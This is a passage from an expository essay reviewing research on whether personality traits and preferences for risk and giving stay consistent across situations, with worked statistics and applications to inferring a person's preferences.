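The formula also helps reconcile Mischel's low correlations with Epstein's high ones. If behaviour in different situations correlates at .14, even a perfect measure of a person's average will correlate with a single act at only .37, close to the upper limit Mischel and Nisbett described, although the averages can still be very stable.

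How much averaging helps someone learn what Ana wants depends on the task. An assistant setting her charity budget for the year may need only her average over many past gifts. But that average is a weak guide for deciding how much to give a particular stranger this afternoon, and including more past gifts in it will soon stop helping.

These calculations assume that every pair of situations has the same correlation, although Newcomb's correlations varied widely. If the new situation closely resembles some of the old ones, a learner can do better than √r by giving the similar ones more weight. The calculations also assume that the new situation comes from the same range as the old ones, so a boy's average at camp might predict his behaviour at school less well than calculated. The limit applies only to predictions from a person's average, so a learner that also knows how Ana responds to closeness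 or need could predict her next gift more accurately.

### Averaging over days is not averaging over situations

Mischel and Philip Peake objected in 1982 that a lack of averaging could not explain the early findings, because the early researchers had already averaged. Newcomb had recorded the boys' behaviour day after day, so his figure of .14 came from comparing scores based on repeated observations in each situation.

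The objection matters because averaging over days and averaging over situations remove different parts of behaviour. Let P, I and E be the variances of the person effect, the person-by-situation interaction and error. Two single observations of the same people in different situations will correlate at

P / (P + I + E)

If we observe each person on m days in each situation and average over the days, this becomes

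P / (P + I + E/m)

Observing people for more days reduces the error but not the interaction, so the correlation can't rise above P / (P + I). If Ana is especially generous to friends and Ben to strangers, another month of observation will show the same difference. Averaging over many different situations reduces the interaction as well, because extra generosity to one kind of person is then only a small part of each person's average.

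If Newcomb watched the boys for long enough to remove all error, a correlation of .14 would mean that the interaction was about six times as large as the person effect. Some later studies found the two to be about equal. Lakey describes research in which Dutch and Italian students rated themselves in many situations on the five broad traits that psychologists use most: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Persons, situations and the interaction each accounted for about 12 percent of the variation. A second study of Dutch students, which added ratings by their peers, put persons and the interaction at about 20 percent each. If the person effect and the interaction are equal, averages over many days in two situations could correlate at up to .50. But these studies relied on ratings, while Newcomb recorded what the boys did.

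Mischel and Peake also collected their own data at a college in the American Midwest. They asked students there which behaviours and settings were relevant to conscientiousness, then repeatedly observed over a semester how conscientious students were in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. The students they observed acted much the same whenever very similar situations recurred, but someone who was more conscientious than most in one kind of situation could be less conscientious than most in another.

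The students who behaved more steadily in similar situations saw themselves as more consistent, but how much their behaviour changed between different kinds of situation was unrelated to how consistent they thought they were. Someone who always arrives on time for the same class may think of herself as punctual, even if she returns every library book late. Asking people how consistent they are may therefore tell us little about whether their behaviour carries over to new situations.

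Diener and Larsen compared people's average responses with their responses at single moments in daily life. They gave 42 students at the University of Illinois watches that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. Each time, the students reported how they felt and what they were doing, for a total of 3,512 reports. The table shows the correlations between students' responses when alone and when talking to other people, corrected for unreliable measurement.

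| | Averages | Single moments |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | .94 | .44 |
| Negative feelings | .81 | .16 |
| Positive feelings | .72 | .10 |
| Physical activity | .15 | .01 |
| Wanting company | .13 | .01 |

Diener and Larsen did not observe the correlations between single moments directly. They worked backwards from the averages with the Spearman-Brown formula, which becomes

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

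where R is the correlation between averages. The students gave about 22 reports in each situation, so a correlation of .72 for positive feelings implies about .10 for single moments. This method assumes that averages over more and more reports would eventually correlate perfectly, which may not be true if some people are lastingly happier alone and others in company.

Averaging made a large difference for feelings but hardly any for physical activity and wanting company. A student who wanted company more than most while talking to people did not reliably want it more than most while alone, even over six weeks. The results also depended on which situations Diener and Larsen compared. Physical activity correlated much better between new and familiar situations, at .76 for averages. So no single number can describe how consistent people are.

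### A steady average with wide swings around it

William Fleeson's *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001) reports three studies of how much the same person changes from moment to moment. Participants described their current behaviour repeatedly over two to three weeks of ordinary life. The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. Someone with a low average for extraversion was sometimes talkative and bold, and someone with a high average was sometimes quiet. Yet people's averages were almost perfectly stable, and as mentioned earlier, they correlated at about .9 between weeks.

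Fleeson therefore treats a trait as the whole distribution of a person's states, including both its average and its spread. Some people also consistently varied more than others. For extraversion, this was partly because they responded more strongly to cues in the situation.

*How Stable, Really?* (2022) reviews later work by Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher, who combined similar studies. People's scores on ordinary personality questionnaires generally predicted their average behaviour. But a person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than average behaviour varied from person to person, especially in extraversion and conscientiousness.

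The Spearman-Brown formula shows how people can vary this much and still have such stable averages. If each person reports five times a day, a weekly average covers 35 reports. For the averages from two weeks to correlate at .9, single reports need to correlate at only about .20. A researcher who saw only the weekly averages could easily think that people hardly change, while one who saw only two reports from each person could think that people have almost no lasting tendencies.

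### Does the stability come from the person?

A stable average doesn't prove that the stability comes from the person, since the average also depends on the situations they are in. If Ana works in an office full of friends and Ben serves strangers in a shop, Ana will give more on average every week even if both follow the same rule of giving more to friends than to strangers.

Even small differences in surroundings can have this effect, because averaging magnifies them too. In a study of daily life reported in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026), lasting differences between people accounted for only 11 percent of the variation in how sociable they perceived their situations to be. But the Spearman-Brown formula implies that people's averages over one set of 35 such ratings would correlate at about .81 with their averages over another. If sociable situations make everyone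 more talkative, part of the stability in people's average talkativeness will come from how sociable their usual situations are.

Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, tried to separate the effects of the people acting, the situations and the observers. They brought participants into a laboratory to control the situations and have observers rate the participants' behaviour. Each person's behaviour still varied widely, but their average remained stable. This suggests that much of the stability comes from the people themselves, and not just from their usual surroundings or how they tend to describe themselves. Outside the laboratory, however, people often choose their surroundings, and an outgoing person who seeks out parties will seem more consistent because of it.

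*Distinguishing simple and residual consistencies in functionally equivalent and non-equivalent situations* (Horstmann, Rauthmann and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same problem with someone who is always first on the dance floor at conference dinners. People who see her only at these dinners can't tell whether she loves dancing in general or just dances at conferences. Horstmann and colleagues ran four studies, with 671 people in total, to separate these possibilities. Participants first rated their general traits. They then either described on two occasions how they would act in imagined situations, or reported how they were acting in daily life.

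For each report, the researchers subtracted what the person's general trait score predicted and checked whether the remainder was similar in another situation. The remainders were consistent too, to a degree that depended on how similar the situations were. For example, if someone danced more at one conference dinner than her general liking for dancing predicted, she would tend to do so again at the next. A learner given only her general trait score would underestimate her dancing at conference dinners, while one given only data from those dinners would overestimate it elsewhere.

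Horstmann and colleagues also found that people who were consistent in one trait were only slightly more likely to be consistent in another. Diener and Larsen had found that some people were more consistent than others across all the pairs of situations they studied, but they compared the same feeling or behaviour each time. Even if Ana is equally talkative everywhere, she may be more careful or generous in some situations than in others.

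### Recent studies of daily life

Recent studies have often found people to be more consistent than earlier studies did. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, differences between people accounted for 48 percent of the variation in extraverted behaviour and 58 percent in agreeable behaviour, with the other three traits in between. Earlier studies had put the share at 18 to 33 percent. This share is also the expected correlation between the same people's behaviour at two random moments. If the share is 18 percent, even a perfect measure of people's average behaviour can correlate at no more than .42 with their behaviour at a single moment. If it is 58 percent, the limit is .76.

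*How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* (2021) found shares of 31 to 55 percent for behaviour and 54 to 67 percent for inner experiences. People's average levels of neurotic, extraverted and open experiences correlated at .93 to .96 from one week to the next.

These figures are compatible with Newcomb's result because they measure something different. Newcomb compared the boys' behaviour between situations. In studies of daily life, the random moments come from each person's own routine, so two moments often involve the same family, job or home. Lindner, Stieger and colleagues (2023), in *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, found that the people someone is with, the place and the activity each contribute to how they act and feel. Someone with an unvarying routine could therefore look very consistent without having faced a different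 kind of situation.

Self-reports could also exaggerate consistency if some people prefer high numbers. Diener and Larsen checked for this by asking their students how strong a feeling each number stood for. Adjusting for these answers, and for a tendency to respond in socially desirable ways, lowered the correlation between people's average positive feelings in the two halves of the study only from .79 to .76. In their sample, at least, differences in how people used the scale explained little of the stability.

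The largest samples come from personality questionnaires that people fill in repeatedly over the years. The psychologists Wright and Jackson analysed data on 21,616 people who had answered four to nine times, and found that each person's pattern of answers was usually very similar to their earlier pattern. But to say how sociable they generally are, people have to average over situations. Similar answers years later show that their overall picture of themselves has lasted, but their behaviour could still differ greatly between a party and a meeting on the same day.

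## Is a person's pattern of change across situations itself stable?

Two people can be equally generous on average and still differ, year after year, in whom they give to. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) argue that psychologists should look for stability in such patterns.

### The summer-camp study

Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright published the best-known test of this claim in 1994. Observers watched children aged 7 to 13 at a six-week residential summer camp, for an average of 167 hours per child. According to Mischel, the camp was also a treatment programme for children with behaviour problems, particularly aggression, so the results may not hold for other children.

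Earlier researchers had usually defined situations by place or activity, such as woodworking or the dining hall. But knowing how a boy behaves at woodworking does little to predict how he will behave anywhere else. Shoda's team therefore looked for features that occur in many places and matter to the children. They asked children and staff to describe particular children in detail, and picked out the conditions in these descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The features that stood out were whether an encounter was pleasant and whether the other person was an adult or a child.

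The team chose five situations that combined these features. The three unpleasant situations were an adult warning the child, an adult imposing a "time out" from the group's activity, and another child teasing, provoking or threatening the child. The two pleasant ones were an adult praising the child and another child making a friendly approach.

The researchers calculated how often each child showed each behaviour in each situation. They then subtracted the average for all the children in that situation, which removes the situation effect, and divided by the standard deviation. A score of +1 for verbal aggression after teasing means that a child was one standard deviation more verbally aggressive than average when teased. A child's five scores for a behaviour, one for each situation, make up a situation-behaviour profile.

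The researchers computed each profile twice, from separate sets of occasions, and correlated the two versions. A correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so being more aggressive than others in every situation would not raise a child's correlation. Only the interaction and error remain, and if there were only error, the correlations would average about zero.

One child was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression when an adult gave a warning, but below average when a peer approached in a friendly way. This child's profile correlated at .89 between the two sets of occasions. Another child was especially aggressive when a peer approached in a friendly way, but not when an adult gave a warning, and that child's profile correlated at .49. The table shows the averages for all the children.

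| | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Physical aggression | not computed | .32 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
| Friendly, helpful talk | .19 | .20 |

All four averages in the first column are higher than chance would plausibly produce. In the second column, this is true only of aggression and compliance. For these two behaviours, the children differed in which kind of unpleasant treatment affected them most, as well as in how badly they reacted to unpleasant treatment in general.

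The averages are stronger evidence than any one child's profile. If scores follow a bell curve and a profile is pure noise, a correlation over five situations will still reach .49 about one time in five. It will reach .89 only about one time in fifty, but a study of many children will probably include a few such cases.

We can use the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate how much observation a reliable profile requires. If each set of occasions covered half the summer, a profile from the whole summer should correlate with one from a comparable summer at about .64 for verbal aggression and .32 for friendly talk. To reach .80, observers would need more than two summers for verbal aggression. For friendly talk, the children would grow up before observers had enough data, because it would take more than eight summers.

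Some people may not have a stable pattern. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed Mischel and Peake's observations of conscientiousness among 63 college students. Profiles correlated at nearly .5 between occasions among students who saw themselves as consistent, but the correlation was negligible among those who saw themselves as inconsistent. *Idiographic Traits*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, reports a similar finding that individuals have their own personality structures, but these last over time only for some people.

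### How a stable person can produce changing behaviour

Mischel and Shoda explain these patterns with a model they call the cognitive-affective personality system. It contains five kinds of mental unit: ways of interpreting people and events, expectations and beliefs, feelings, goals and values, and the skills and plans a person can use. Connected units can activate or inhibit each other.

When someone enters a situation, the features they notice activate some of these units, which activate or inhibit others until they produce a plan of action. For example, a patient waiting for test results notices signs of danger and interprets them as a threat to her health. This makes her anxious, so she looks for more signs of danger. She comes to believe she can't control the outcome, expects the worst and starts to act defensively. Her actions may then change the situation.

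Different units become active in different situations, but the connections between them stay much the same unless the person learns something new or otherwise changes. Mischel and Shoda imagine a woman who becomes irritated when she thinks people are ignoring her, and a man who becomes irritated when people tell him personal stories. In a quiet office she is irritable and he is content, while in a chatty one it is the other way round.

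In a computer simulation, Mischel and Shoda gave 100 imaginary people different connections and exposed each of them to 15 situations. The imaginary people's profiles across the situations had an average stability of .66, and 90 of the 100 scored above .20. Some also had higher averages than others, although the program contained no unit for a general disposition. The same connections could therefore produce both a person's pattern across situations and their average level of a trait.

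The simulation shows that such a system can produce both kinds of stability, but it doesn't show that people have such a system. Mischel and Shoda note that the size of the correlations depends on how much randomness the programmer puts in. The model is also so flexible that some set of connections would fit almost any stable profile. To test it on a particular person, we would need separate evidence of their goals and beliefs, and a prediction made in advance.

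William Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme's Whole Trait Theory combines this kind of explanation with ordinary traits. It keeps Fleeson's description of a trait as a distribution of states and adds the processes that produce those states, including how the person interprets situations and what goals they pursue. Someone may be extraverted on average because they often want company or excitement, and unusually talkative at parties because parties offer both. These goals are a better target for a learner interested in values than the person's average behavior or its pattern across situations, because both partly result from the goals.

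### Measuring the pattern as a slope

A profile requires the same few kinds of situation to come up again and again. Fleeson and others have used a more flexible measure, the situation contingency, which is how strongly a person's behaviour changes with some feature of the situation. To estimate it, researchers fit a line to each person's reports:

behaviour = a + b × (feature now − person's usual level of the feature) + error

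Here a is the person's average behaviour and b is the contingency. Suppose we rate how close Ana is to each person who asks her for money, on a scale from 0 to 6. If b is 1, she gives a dollar more for each extra point of closeness. Every gift helps us estimate b, even if no two people who ask are alike, and we can also use the line to predict what she would give someone new. This works only if closeness is the feature that matters to Ana and its effect is roughly linear.

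Beckmann, Birney and colleagues, in *Personality dynamics at work*, tested whether the way a person changes with the situation carries over from one setting to another. They asked 346 professionals at Australian organisations how demanding their current task was, how conscientious they were being and how neurotic they felt. The professionals answered during training exercises repeated over two years and during three weeks of everyday life.

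In everyday life, conscientiousness rose by an average of 0.30 points for each one-point increase in demand. This slope varied between people, with a standard deviation of about 0.19, so if the slopes follow a bell curve, about 6 percent of people became less conscientious as tasks got harder. At the start of the training programme, the average slope was 0.06, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, which under the same assumption implies that more than a third of people became less conscientious on harder exercises.

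People with steeper slopes in training also tended to have steeper slopes in everyday life, but the correlations were only .34 for conscientiousness and .26 for neuroticism. Measurement error lowers these correlations, so the true slopes may be more alike. Even so, a learner that copied Ana's slope from one setting to the other could be badly wrong, because the typical slope was about five times as steep in everyday life as in training.

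*Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics and personality states*, by Kuper, Breil and colleagues, provides the largest body of evidence on how reliable contingencies are. It combines five studies of everyday life, with 952 participants and 32,052 reports. Participants rated their situations on eight characteristics, such as whether there was work to do or someone was facing criticism, and rated their own states on the five broad traits. The average reliability of a contingency was .47, and stability over short periods was .43 after correcting for measurement error.

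Chance variation in the reports lowers the reliability of the estimates, but collecting more reports can raise it. Reliability was .47 with about 34 reports per person, and the Spearman-Brown formula implies that about 150 would raise it to .80. The stability figure means that even with unlimited reports in each period, people's contingencies in one period would correlate at only about .43 with their contingencies in the next. With 34 reports in each, we should expect a correlation of only about .20 (.43 × .47), far below the .9 that Fleeson found for people's average behaviour.

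### How much the pattern adds to the average

Even a pattern that is hard to measure may be worth learning if it improves predictions enough. Horstmann and colleagues provide figures for estimating the improvement. In one of their studies of daily life, 196 people, mostly psychology students in Germany, described their situation and their behaviour every few hours. For each person, the researchers picked six situations that the person had rated as very similar and split them into two sets of three. They then picked a third set of three situations unlike the first six, and averaged the person's behaviour within each set.

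Behaviour correlated at .67 between the two similar sets and at .35 between dissimilar ones. If dissimilar sets share only the person's general tendency, that tendency accounts for about 35 percent of the variation. The similar sets also share the person's particular way of acting in that kind of situation, which accounts for another 32 percent. A perfect measure of the general tendency would then correlate at about .59 (the square root of .35) with behaviour in one of these sets. Also knowing how the person departs from that tendency in that kind of situation would raise the correlation to about .82. A second study, of 202 people in another country, found similar average correlations of .72 and .45.

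These estimates of what a pattern adds are probably high, because the researchers deliberately compared very similar situations with very different ones. Participants also rated their situations and their behaviour at the same time, so a bad mood could have affected both. Much of the research on contingencies has the same problem, because it has relied almost entirely on one method at a time, often self-report, according to *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, a project description from the German research funder DFG.

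Another concern is that people in daily life face different situations, partly by choice. In *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions*, Kuper, von Garrel and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by showing everyone the same situations. In two online studies, 622 and 818 people reported how they would respond to 62 pictures or 62 videos filmed from a first-person perspective. People still differed greatly in which situations affected them and how.

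But their scores on ordinary personality traits explained very little of these differences. Knowing that someone is agreeable hardly helps to predict which features of a situation will matter to them. *Cultural Differences in the Personality Triad*, by Kuper, Gardiner and colleagues, also reports that such interactions between traits and features were small in data from around the world. A learner therefore can't work out Ana's pattern from a short personality test, and has to observe how she responds or ask her.

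### Narrow traits, virtues and mixed traits

Philosophers disagree about what these patterns imply for moral character. In *Lack of Character* (2002), John Doris argues that a virtue such as compassion should lead someone to act well in many situations, including ones that make it difficult. He takes the low consistency psychologists have found as evidence that most people have only local traits. For example, someone might be reliably brave when sailing in rough weather with friends but not in other kinds of danger. The camp profiles fit this view well, since a child could be reliably aggressive towards adults who gave warnings but not towards other people.

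One reply is that researchers may group situations differently than the people they study do. Gopal Sreenivasan raised this objection in 2002 against the early studies of honesty in children. A child who believes in "finders keepers" may not think pocketing stray coins is stealing, so taking them does not show that the child's honesty is inconsistent. In *Virtue as Social Intelligence* (2010), Nancy Snow uses Mischel and Shoda's model to argue that people can have broad traits that are consistent across the situations they themselves see as alike.

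This reply is more convincing for traits in general than for virtues. Suppose someone rarely notices that others are in need, but helps whenever he does. His behavior is consistent with how he sees each situation, but most people would hesitate to call him compassionate, because compassion includes noticing when others are in need.

Christian Miller, in *Moral Character* (2013), agrees with Doris that most people lack the traditional virtues, but thinks they do have broad "mixed" traits. These are made up of beliefs and desires that lead to good behaviour in some situations and bad behaviour in others. For example, many people are willing to cheat if they can gain from it without getting caught, but they also want to think of themselves as honest. They may cheat a little when they have the chance and stop when something reminds them of their moral standards. Their behaviour looks inconsistent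 if we score it for honesty, but the same two desires explain all of it.

Profiles alone can't settle the disagreement between Doris and Miller, because five local traits could produce the same five scores as one mixed trait that responds to several features. But only a mixed trait would give us a basis for predicting behavior in a sixth kind of situation, provided we know which beliefs and desires it contains.

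### Predicting behaviour in a new kind of situation

A learner faces the same problem. It can use a stable profile to predict what the person will usually do in kinds of situation it has already seen, but for a new kind, it has to identify which features of the situations produced the pattern.

The child at the camp who became aggressive when adults gave warnings may have been reacting to disapproval from adults, or to anyone who gave an order to stop. Both explanations fit because only adults gave such orders in the five situations. If another child, the captain of a team, ordered this child to stop playing, the two explanations would lead us to expect different behavior. We should expect a lot of aggression if the child reacts to orders from anyone, but no unusual aggression if the child reacts only to disapproval from adults.

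The number of possible explanations for a person's pattern of change grows quickly with the number of features that might matter. Even if measurements were perfect and the effects of separate features simply added up, data from five kinds of situation could determine at most a baseline and the effects of four features. Real situations have many more features, including who is watching, how tired the person is and what happened just before. Saucier, Bel-Bahar and Fernandez (2007) point out that the lack of a representative set of situations has held back research on profiles. Without one, researchers can't say how much of a person's life a profile covers.

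The camp researchers narrowed the possible features by asking people who knew the children. A learner could similarly ask Ana why she gave her friend more than the stranger. If she says closeness matters to her and need does not, the learner can test her answer by watching what she gives to a friend in urgent need.

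## Do attitudes to risk and giving carry over from one task to another?

The consistency of behaviours such as talking, cheating and losing one's temper is only indirect evidence about preferences. Psychologists and economists have also measured some preferences directly, especially people's willingness to take risks and to give up money for others. If Ana has a single attitude to risk, different ways of measuring it should give similar results. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity.

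### Three ways to measure an attitude to risk

The simplest way to measure people's attitudes to risk is to ask them whether they generally take risks or avoid them, or how likely they would be to go white-water rafting. A second method is to ask how often they do risky things, such as smoking, gambling or getting drunk. The third is to give them a task, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that earns more money with each pump but may burst. Many economists trust tasks most because people's choices in them have consequences, unlike their answers to questions.

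*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared all three. In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 each spent a day completing 39 measures: 22 self-descriptions, eight measures of frequency and nine scores from eight tasks. Most tasks involved real money, and participants could double or lose a starting bonus of 15 Swiss francs or 10 euros.

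Scores on the tasks correlated on average at only .08 with each other and .06 with the self-descriptions. The self-descriptions correlated at .20 with each other, even though they covered areas as different as health, sport and investing. The researchers also ranked everyone from most to least risk-taking on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. For the tasks, these averages varied little more than they would have if the ranks had been random.

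By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of nine task scores that correlate at .08 with one another should correlate at about .44 with an average of nine more of the same kind. An average of 22 self-descriptions that correlate at .20 should correlate at about .85 with an average of another 22. A learner would need about 63 task scores to reach the same correlation.

### What the general factor rests on

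Frey and colleagues also looked for a general factor, a single number for each person that would help explain why scores on different measures go together. Nobody can observe such a number, so researchers estimate it from the correlations. In simplified form, their model is

score = a × general factor + b × specific factor + remainder

The number a, called a loading, shows how strongly a measure reflects the general factor. Specific factors cover what a few related measures, such as questions about investing, have in common. With everything on a standard scale, two measures with loadings of .6 and .5 on the general factor should correlate at .6 × .5 = .30 if they share nothing else. A measure with a loading of zero should not correlate with either.

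The model explained 31 percent of the variation in all the scores. The general factor accounted for 61 percent of that, or about 19 percent of the total. Similar models of intelligence tests have explained about 50 percent.

The factor was also stable. When 109 of the participants repeated the measures six months later, their scores on it correlated at .85 with their earlier scores. For single measures, the average correlation was .68 for self-descriptions, .65 for frequencies and .46 for tasks. Combining many measures removes some error, which partly explains the higher figure, but it doesn't guarantee stability. One of the specific factors combined several kinds of lottery choice and was not much more stable than the separate lottery tasks.

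But the general factor explained little or nothing about how people behaved in the tasks. When the researchers kept only the 13 measures that met a stricter standard, no tasks remained. The frequencies are self-reports too, so the factor is based almost entirely on what people say about themselves. A lasting attitude to risk could produce this result, but so could a lasting self-image. If Ben thinks of himself as daring, he may give daring answers to every questionnaire whether or not he acts that way.

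Frey and colleagues argue that self-reports reflect more than self-image. They cite a review of research on impulsivity in which self-reports correlated at about .5 with reports by others who knew the person, compared with about .1 for tasks. This is good evidence that self-reports reflect something other people can see, although Ben's friends may be basing their reports partly on how daring he says he is.

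### Why measurement error is not enough of an explanation

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, is the largest comparison so far. It covers 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents from long-running surveys and other repeated studies. The average correlation between two measures was .17. Measures of different types, such as a task and a self-description, correlated at about .1 or less.

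The researchers also estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. The table shows their averages alongside those from Basel and Berlin.

| | Basel and Berlin: same measure after six months | Basel and Berlin: other measures of the same type | Combined studies: reliability | Combined studies: other measures of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
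| Self-description | .68 | .20 | .61 | .41 |
| Frequency | .65 | .18 | .60 | .21 |
| Tasks | .46 | .08 | .25 | .20 |

Random error lowers correlations, so unreliable measures can disagree even if they measure the same thing. We can estimate what two measures would show without error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation between a task and a self-description in the combined studies to at most about .26 (.1 / √(.25 × .61)). Self-descriptions and frequency measures are both fairly reliable, yet their corrected correlation is only about .17. Measurement error therefore can't be the main reason the three types of measure disagree.

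Measurement error may explain more of the disagreement among tasks. In the combined studies, the correlation between two tasks, corrected for error, is .20 / .25, or .80. In Basel and Berlin it is only .08 / .46, or .17. One likely reason is that the tasks there were more varied. The tasks in the combined studies were nearly all about money, and similar tasks may agree well once we allow for error. These are rough calculations from averages, but Frey and colleagues corrected each correlation separately and still found a clear gap between tasks and the other two types of measure.

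Bagaïni and colleagues asked which features of a pair of measures predicted how well the measures agreed. Reliability accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in agreement. Whether the measures concerned the same area of life accounted for 11 percent, and whether they were the same type of measure accounted for 7.5 percent. So a learner estimating Ana's attitude to financial risk should use evidence that concerns money, not just the most reliable general measure of risk-taking.

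### Other explanations for the disagreement

Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that laboratory tasks may leave little room for individual differences because highly structured situations can overpower people's tendencies, much as a red light stops both cautious and reckless drivers. But in Basel and Berlin, people's scores varied about as much in tasks as in self-descriptions, relative to the average score, so the tasks did not make everyone behave alike. If the explanation is right, tasks must weaken the influence of people's lasting tendencies while leaving plenty of variation from other sources.

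Some of that variation comes from ability. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, report that older adults seem to take more risks than younger ones in tasks where people have to learn from experience that an attractive option is a bad one. A slow learner can therefore look like someone who enjoys risk, which is a good reason to distrust such tasks when comparing age groups. Ability explains less of the variation in Basel and Berlin, where participants were all fairly young and skill with numbers was only weakly related to choices between lotteries.

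Another possibility is that people form a preference when they face a task, drawing on cues in its wording and layout. Different tasks would then produce different preferences, and there might be no single attitude behind them. This could explain why different tasks give conflicting results, but it does not by itself explain why people's answers to the same task, with the same cues, correlated at only .46 after six months. Something else must have changed too, such as their mood or what they remembered.

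Self-descriptions may be steadier because people answer from memories of many occasions, as they do in personality questionnaires, while a task records only a few minutes of behaviour. But this would not make self-descriptions disagree with measures of how often people do something, since both cover long periods.

Part of the explanation for frequencies is that they depend on more than preference. Someone without a car can't drive recklessly. Smoking was the steadiest measure, with an estimated reliability of .91, but many people keep smoking because they are addicted. A learner that treated steady behaviour as proof of preference would conclude that someone who has repeatedly tried and failed to quit wants to smoke.

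### Insurance choices

The stakes in laboratory tasks are small, so participants may not care enough to show their real attitude to risk. Insurance choices are a better test because people use their own money and the sums are larger. Many policies have a deductible, the amount the customer pays on a claim before the insurer pays the rest. A lower deductible reduces the customer's risk but raises the price of the policy.

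Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, tested whether one level of risk aversion per household could explain the deductibles it chose for car and home insurance. They rejected this hypothesis. Many households seemed more averse to risk when insuring their home than their cars.

This is a demanding test, since it requires the same level of risk aversion in every situation. In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) instead tested rank order, meaning whether people who took more risk than others in one choice also did so in the rest. They studied 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa, who made six choices: five about health, drug, dental and disability insurance, and one about how to invest their retirement savings. The health, drug and dental options were all new that year, so employees could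 not keep an old choice. They could keep their old choices for disability insurance and retirement savings, but the results were similar among recent hires, who had made all six choices recently.

The average correlation between choices was .19, but the pairs differed widely. Short-term and long-term disability insurance correlated at .59, and health and drug insurance at .40. Pairs of insurance choices averaged about .27, compared with .04 between insurance and retirement investing. Adjusting for how likely people were to make a claim lowered the correlations only slightly, so they aren't explained only by sick people buying more of every kind of cover.

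Whether these correlations are large depends on what we compare them with. Einav and colleagues found that a person's other insurance choices predicted a given one about four times as well as detailed facts such as age, sex and income. But only about 30 percent of employees made six choices that a single attitude to risk could explain, even when the researchers allowed the general level of risk aversion to differ from one kind of choice to another.

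The size of the stakes also affects whether attitudes to risk carry over. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?*, compared households' choices of insurance deductibles with their choices of liability limits, where much more money is at risk. Households kept their rank order in risk aversion across choices with similar stakes, but not across choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this.

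### How the model affects apparent stability

Whether a household's choices look consistent also depends on the theory we use to interpret them. Suppose a household can pay to lower the deductible on its car and home policies from $500 to $250. On the car policy, the chance of a claim is 2 percent a year, so the lower deductible saves an average of $5 a year, and the household pays $10 for it. On the home policy, the chance is 10 percent, so the average saving is $25, but the household refuses to pay $30.

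Economists usually assume that people know the true probabilities and weigh them correctly. If the household does this, and its aversion to risk doesn't depend on its wealth, paying $10 on the car policy implies that it would pay at least $46 on the home policy, so its refusal to pay $30 looks like a change in its attitude to risk.

Now suppose the household has no aversion to risk but treats a 2 percent chance as 5 percent and a 10 percent chance as 11 percent. The lower deductible then seems worth $12.50 on the car policy and $27.50 on the home policy, so one constant rule explains both choices.

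Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, found that many real households fit this second pattern. From 4,170 households that had each chosen three deductibles, they kept the 3,629 whose choices at least one version of their model could explain. The usual theory, with correct probabilities, fitted about two in five of these, while a theory with no risk aversion but distorted probabilities fitted four in five.

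A more flexible theory fits more households by chance. The researchers used a measure that accounts for this, and the theory that households distort probabilities still did substantially better. So at least some of the instability in the earlier insurance study could come from the assumption that households weigh probabilities correctly.

But the choices can't show why a household treats a 2 percent chance of an accident as if it were 5 percent. The household may wrongly believe that accidents are that common, or it may know the true figure and give small chances extra weight. An assistant buying insurance for the household would need to know which, because it should correct a false belief but might have to respect a preference.

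### Giving and cooperation

Researchers study giving with simple games played for real money. In a dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. In a trust game, one person sends money to another, the experimenter increases the amount, and the recipient decides how much to return. In a public goods game, each person decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits the whole group.

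In 2014, Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand reported that people behave fairly consistently across such games. In one of their studies, 576 participants played all three, taking both roles in the trust game, and also played games in which they could pay to punish others. A single factor linked the four decisions about giving and cooperating, and a different one linked the decisions about punishment. Peysakhovich and his colleagues concluded that people have a general and lasting inclination to help others even at a loss to themselves, which they called the cooperative phenotype.

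In *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017) also found, among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, that those who cooperated more in one game tended to cooperate more in others. The more cooperative people were also more likely to say that they trusted strangers. Behaviour was about equally stable over time in Norway and the United States, the two countries where the researchers tested this.

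These results seem more encouraging than those for risk, but the games have a lot in common. Participants usually decide how to divide a small sum with a stranger they will never meet, and they know that researchers are watching. People who give consistently across these games may not be as generous in other situations, such as when a friend needs help moving house.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, tested this by comparing how the same people behaved in several games and outside them. Behaviour in the games explained little of what people did in real situations or said they had done in the past. Only one of forty correlations between games and real situations was statistically significant, according to LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*. We would expect about two significant results by chance from forty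 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, and none remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

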